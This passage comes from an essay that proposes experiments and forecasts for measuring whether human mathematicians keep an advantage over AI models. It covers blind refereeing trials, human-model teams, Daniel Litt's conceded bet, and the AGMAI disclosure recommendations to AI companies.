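Some versions of this test need fewer resources. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, restate famous discoveries as puzzles without the usual terminology, though a model may still recognise them. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests building artificial worlds whose hidden laws no model can have read about. According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues did something similar in July. They gave a model data from simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of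 gravity, and the model produced a different wrong law for each system.

Researchers could also use the training cutoff that every ordinary model has. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) tests whether a model from 2024 can pick out the main results of mathematics papers. Its author collected 3,150 papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026 to compare with older ones and see whether the model was remembering papers. Researchers could similarly ask a model for new definitions and check which ones mathematicians introduced after its training ended. This test could use much stronger models, but only a year or two of later mathematics would be available, and machines helped produce some of it.

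### Blind trials of explaining and refereeing

To compare explanations, researchers would randomly assign readers to a person's or a machine's account of the same proof, then test what they had learned. If 50% of one group and 60% of the other could adapt the proof to a new theorem, researchers would need nearly 400 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few research topics have 800 qualified readers, but researchers could use fewer if each person read about several proofs.

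A refereeing trial would need fewer people. Researchers would plant errors in unpublished manuscripts and give human referees and models the same number of hours to find them. They would also have to count false alarms, since a referee could catch every error by objecting to every line. People would have an advantage if readers learned more from them or if their reports were more accurate. That advantage would count as lasting if it persisted against models trained for these tasks.

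The main confounder is the human text used for comparison. A brilliant expositor and an average one could give opposite results, and many authors now write with AI, so the "human" text may be partly machine-written. The nearest attempts so far are a 2013 experiment, which tested only whether readers could tell a program's proofs from students' proofs, and First Proof's blind grading, which included no human solutions.

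### Teams against machines

To test whether a mathematician working with a model outperforms the same model alone, researchers would randomly assign each problem to one or the other, with equal computing power and time. If the model solved 20% of its problems alone and the teams solved 30% of theirs, researchers would need about 290 problems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if the teams and the model alone tried every problem, because both would probably succeed or both would fail on most of them.

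A third group should pair the model with a program that tells it to keep going, since encouragement alone seems to have helped in some of the 2026 cases. Private knowledge is another confounder, so researchers should give both sides notes on any relevant unpublished failures the person remembers.

The advantage would be stable only if teams kept beating later generations of the machine, since human players also improved on chess programs for some years before their help stopped mattering. If teams did no better than the machine with automatic encouragement, people would have no joint advantage on that kind of problem. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment in research mathematics. It would be easier than training a model on old books, but it needs hundreds of problems and mathematicians willing to spend weeks on it.

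### Waiting for definitions to spread

The slowest test would record the new definitions that people and machines publish in a given year, then count how many of them mathematicians use on other problems five and ten years later. Most human definitions never catch on, so the test has to compare rates. If one human definition in 50 succeeded, 400 machine-made definitions would need about eight successes to match. If human definitions kept succeeding at a much higher rate than those from several generations of models, that would be good evidence that humans have a lasting advantage at building theories, while equal rates would be evidence against it.

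Ideas can become popular for reasons other than quality. OpenAI promised in October to fund workshops, conferences and special programs about major AI results, which will probably spread the ideas in them whether or not they are the best available. Researchers should count papers by people separately from papers by machines, because a definition that suits machines may be useless to people.

The test has hardly begun, because definitions published this year cannot have a five-year record before 2031. According to OpenAI, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture had already inspired further work in mathematics and computer science by August. That is a promising sign for machine mathematics, but the disproof concerns a construction rather than a new definition, and OpenAI was describing its own result.

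### Litt's bet and other forecasts

People who disagree about the future can also bet on it publicly. In March 2025 Daniel Litt mocked exaggerated claims about AI on social media, and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu offered him a bet. Under the terms given in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt would pay $750 if, by 2030, AI could autonomously produce number theory papers that he judged as good as those in the 2025 volumes of the *Annals of Mathematics*. Otherwise Besiroglu would pay him $250. At those odds, Litt could expect to gain only if his chance of losing was below 25%.

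Litt conceded in early August 2026, less than 18 months later. AI had not yet produced such a paper, but he expected it to happen "very soon". The ten results that OpenAI had just announced, along with other developments, had changed his mind about the pace of progress. His concession is therefore evidence only of a change in an informed sceptic's expectations. The terms sensibly compared new papers with those of a fixed year, so the standard could not rise as machines improved. Their weakness was that Litt judged the outcome while having money at stake, though he evidently did not abuse this.

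Litt's explanation is more useful than the outcome. He had assumed that a machine able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, and he now thinks this is "definitely not true". He had also noticed that models lacked skills that people use in research. Some of these skills were easier for models to acquire than he expected, and others were unnecessary because the models were so far ahead in other respects. Testing machines on a task is therefore safer than arguing that they cannot do it because they lack a skill that people need for it.

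Litt's later post *The End of Mathematics* describes a scenario, which he says is "not a prediction", in which mathematics might stall despite superhuman AI mathematicians. It comes from a talk at a meeting that took such AI as its premise. In the scenario, models take over theory-building and conjecturing from about 2029. Litt does state one view of his own, that he sees no reason why models won't be able to check whether formal statements mean what people intended. A refereeing trial could test whether they can.

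Other current forecasts are vaguer. Jacob Tsimerman's suggestion that AI will be superhuman "within a few years" has no deadline. Gowers doubted in May that the human advantage at finding proofs with long hints would last two years. That gives a date in 2028, but nobody is measuring hint lengths. A better forecast would name a test, a date and a probability. For example, a believer in human theory-building might give a 90% chance that no machine-made definition from 2026 will appear in ten papers by unrelated mathematicians before 2032.

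One common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it does not, while a 60% forecast scores 0.16 or 0.36. This discourages exaggerated confidence, and after a few dozen forecasts the scores would show whose view of the human advantage had been more accurate.

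### What mathematicians want companies to disclose

Independent tests take time, so for now much of the evidence comes from AI companies. In 2026 OpenAI approached several mathematicians about joining an external advisory board. They instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine unpaid members include Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. The group asked mathematicians how companies should release results and got over 600 replies.

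AGMAI published its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* on 29 September 2026. Several of the items it requests would help settle whether people have an advantage.

| What companies should disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | Readers can compare one generation with the next |
| Prompts | They reveal how much of the idea came from a person |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | It helps to trace where the key idea came from |
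| Time and estimated cost | People and machines can be compared on equal terms |
| Number of failures on comparable problems | It turns a list of successes into a success rate |
| How the company chose the problems | It indicates which other problems the rate might apply to |

The unit distance problem shows how such details help. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* explains that the model produced the mathematics in one go, and that people then improved the writing with Codex, another OpenAI system. Without that information, readers might have credited the first model with the exposition or suspected that people had supplied some of the ideas. The paper also quotes the passage where the model's reasoning turns to number fields, which "deserve a closer look".

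OpenAI followed part of the advice a week later. With its October papers, it published the number of problems attempted, estimates of the computing used, and ten summaries of the model's reasoning for more than 370 groups of results. The announcement did not mention releasing the prompts. Readers can calculate an overall success rate from the published results and the number of problems attempted, but AGMAI had asked about failures on problems "of comparable difficulty". That information would show whether the model had mostly solved the easier problems.

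AGMAI also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. TechSpot reports that OpenAI refused, saying such testing helps it develop better tools for science. Outsiders cannot repeat a run on a private model, so they have to take the company's word for how it went. But if companies stopped, nobody would know what the strongest models could do until their release. Letting independent organisers run sealed problems on private models would address both concerns, provided the company could not see the questions.

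The Leiden Declaration asks commercial users of AI to meet the same standards as academic researchers, according to the University of Edinburgh. AGMAI goes further by asking for failures and costs to be reported, since mathematicians rarely publish either. Mathematicians may also be getting more secretive. Several of Litt's colleagues told him they no longer discuss unfinished work, since a model can now nearly reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas. If that continues, it will be harder to tell which ideas people contributed.

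### Which tests bear on which claims

Most of the six tests concern absolute advantage, because each compares people and machines at a single task. Comparative advantage depends on how much of one kind of work each side gives up to do another, so measuring it requires at least two tests that record time as well as quality.

| Claim | Tests that bear on it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
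| Some mathematical act is impossible for any machine | Date-limited training if the act is building a theory; sealed problems if it is finding a proof | One clear case of a machine doing it |
| People have an absolute advantage at a task | Sealed problems, hint length, date-limited training, blind trials or the spread of definitions, depending on the task | Machines do at least as well |
| People have a comparative advantage at a task | Sealed problems and blind trials of exposition together | The machine gives up less other work to do the task |
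| People have a joint advantage | Random assignment to teams or to the machine alone | Teams do no better than the machine |
| Mathematics counts as mathematics only if humans do it | None: no test of ability can reach this claim | No result that a machine achieves |
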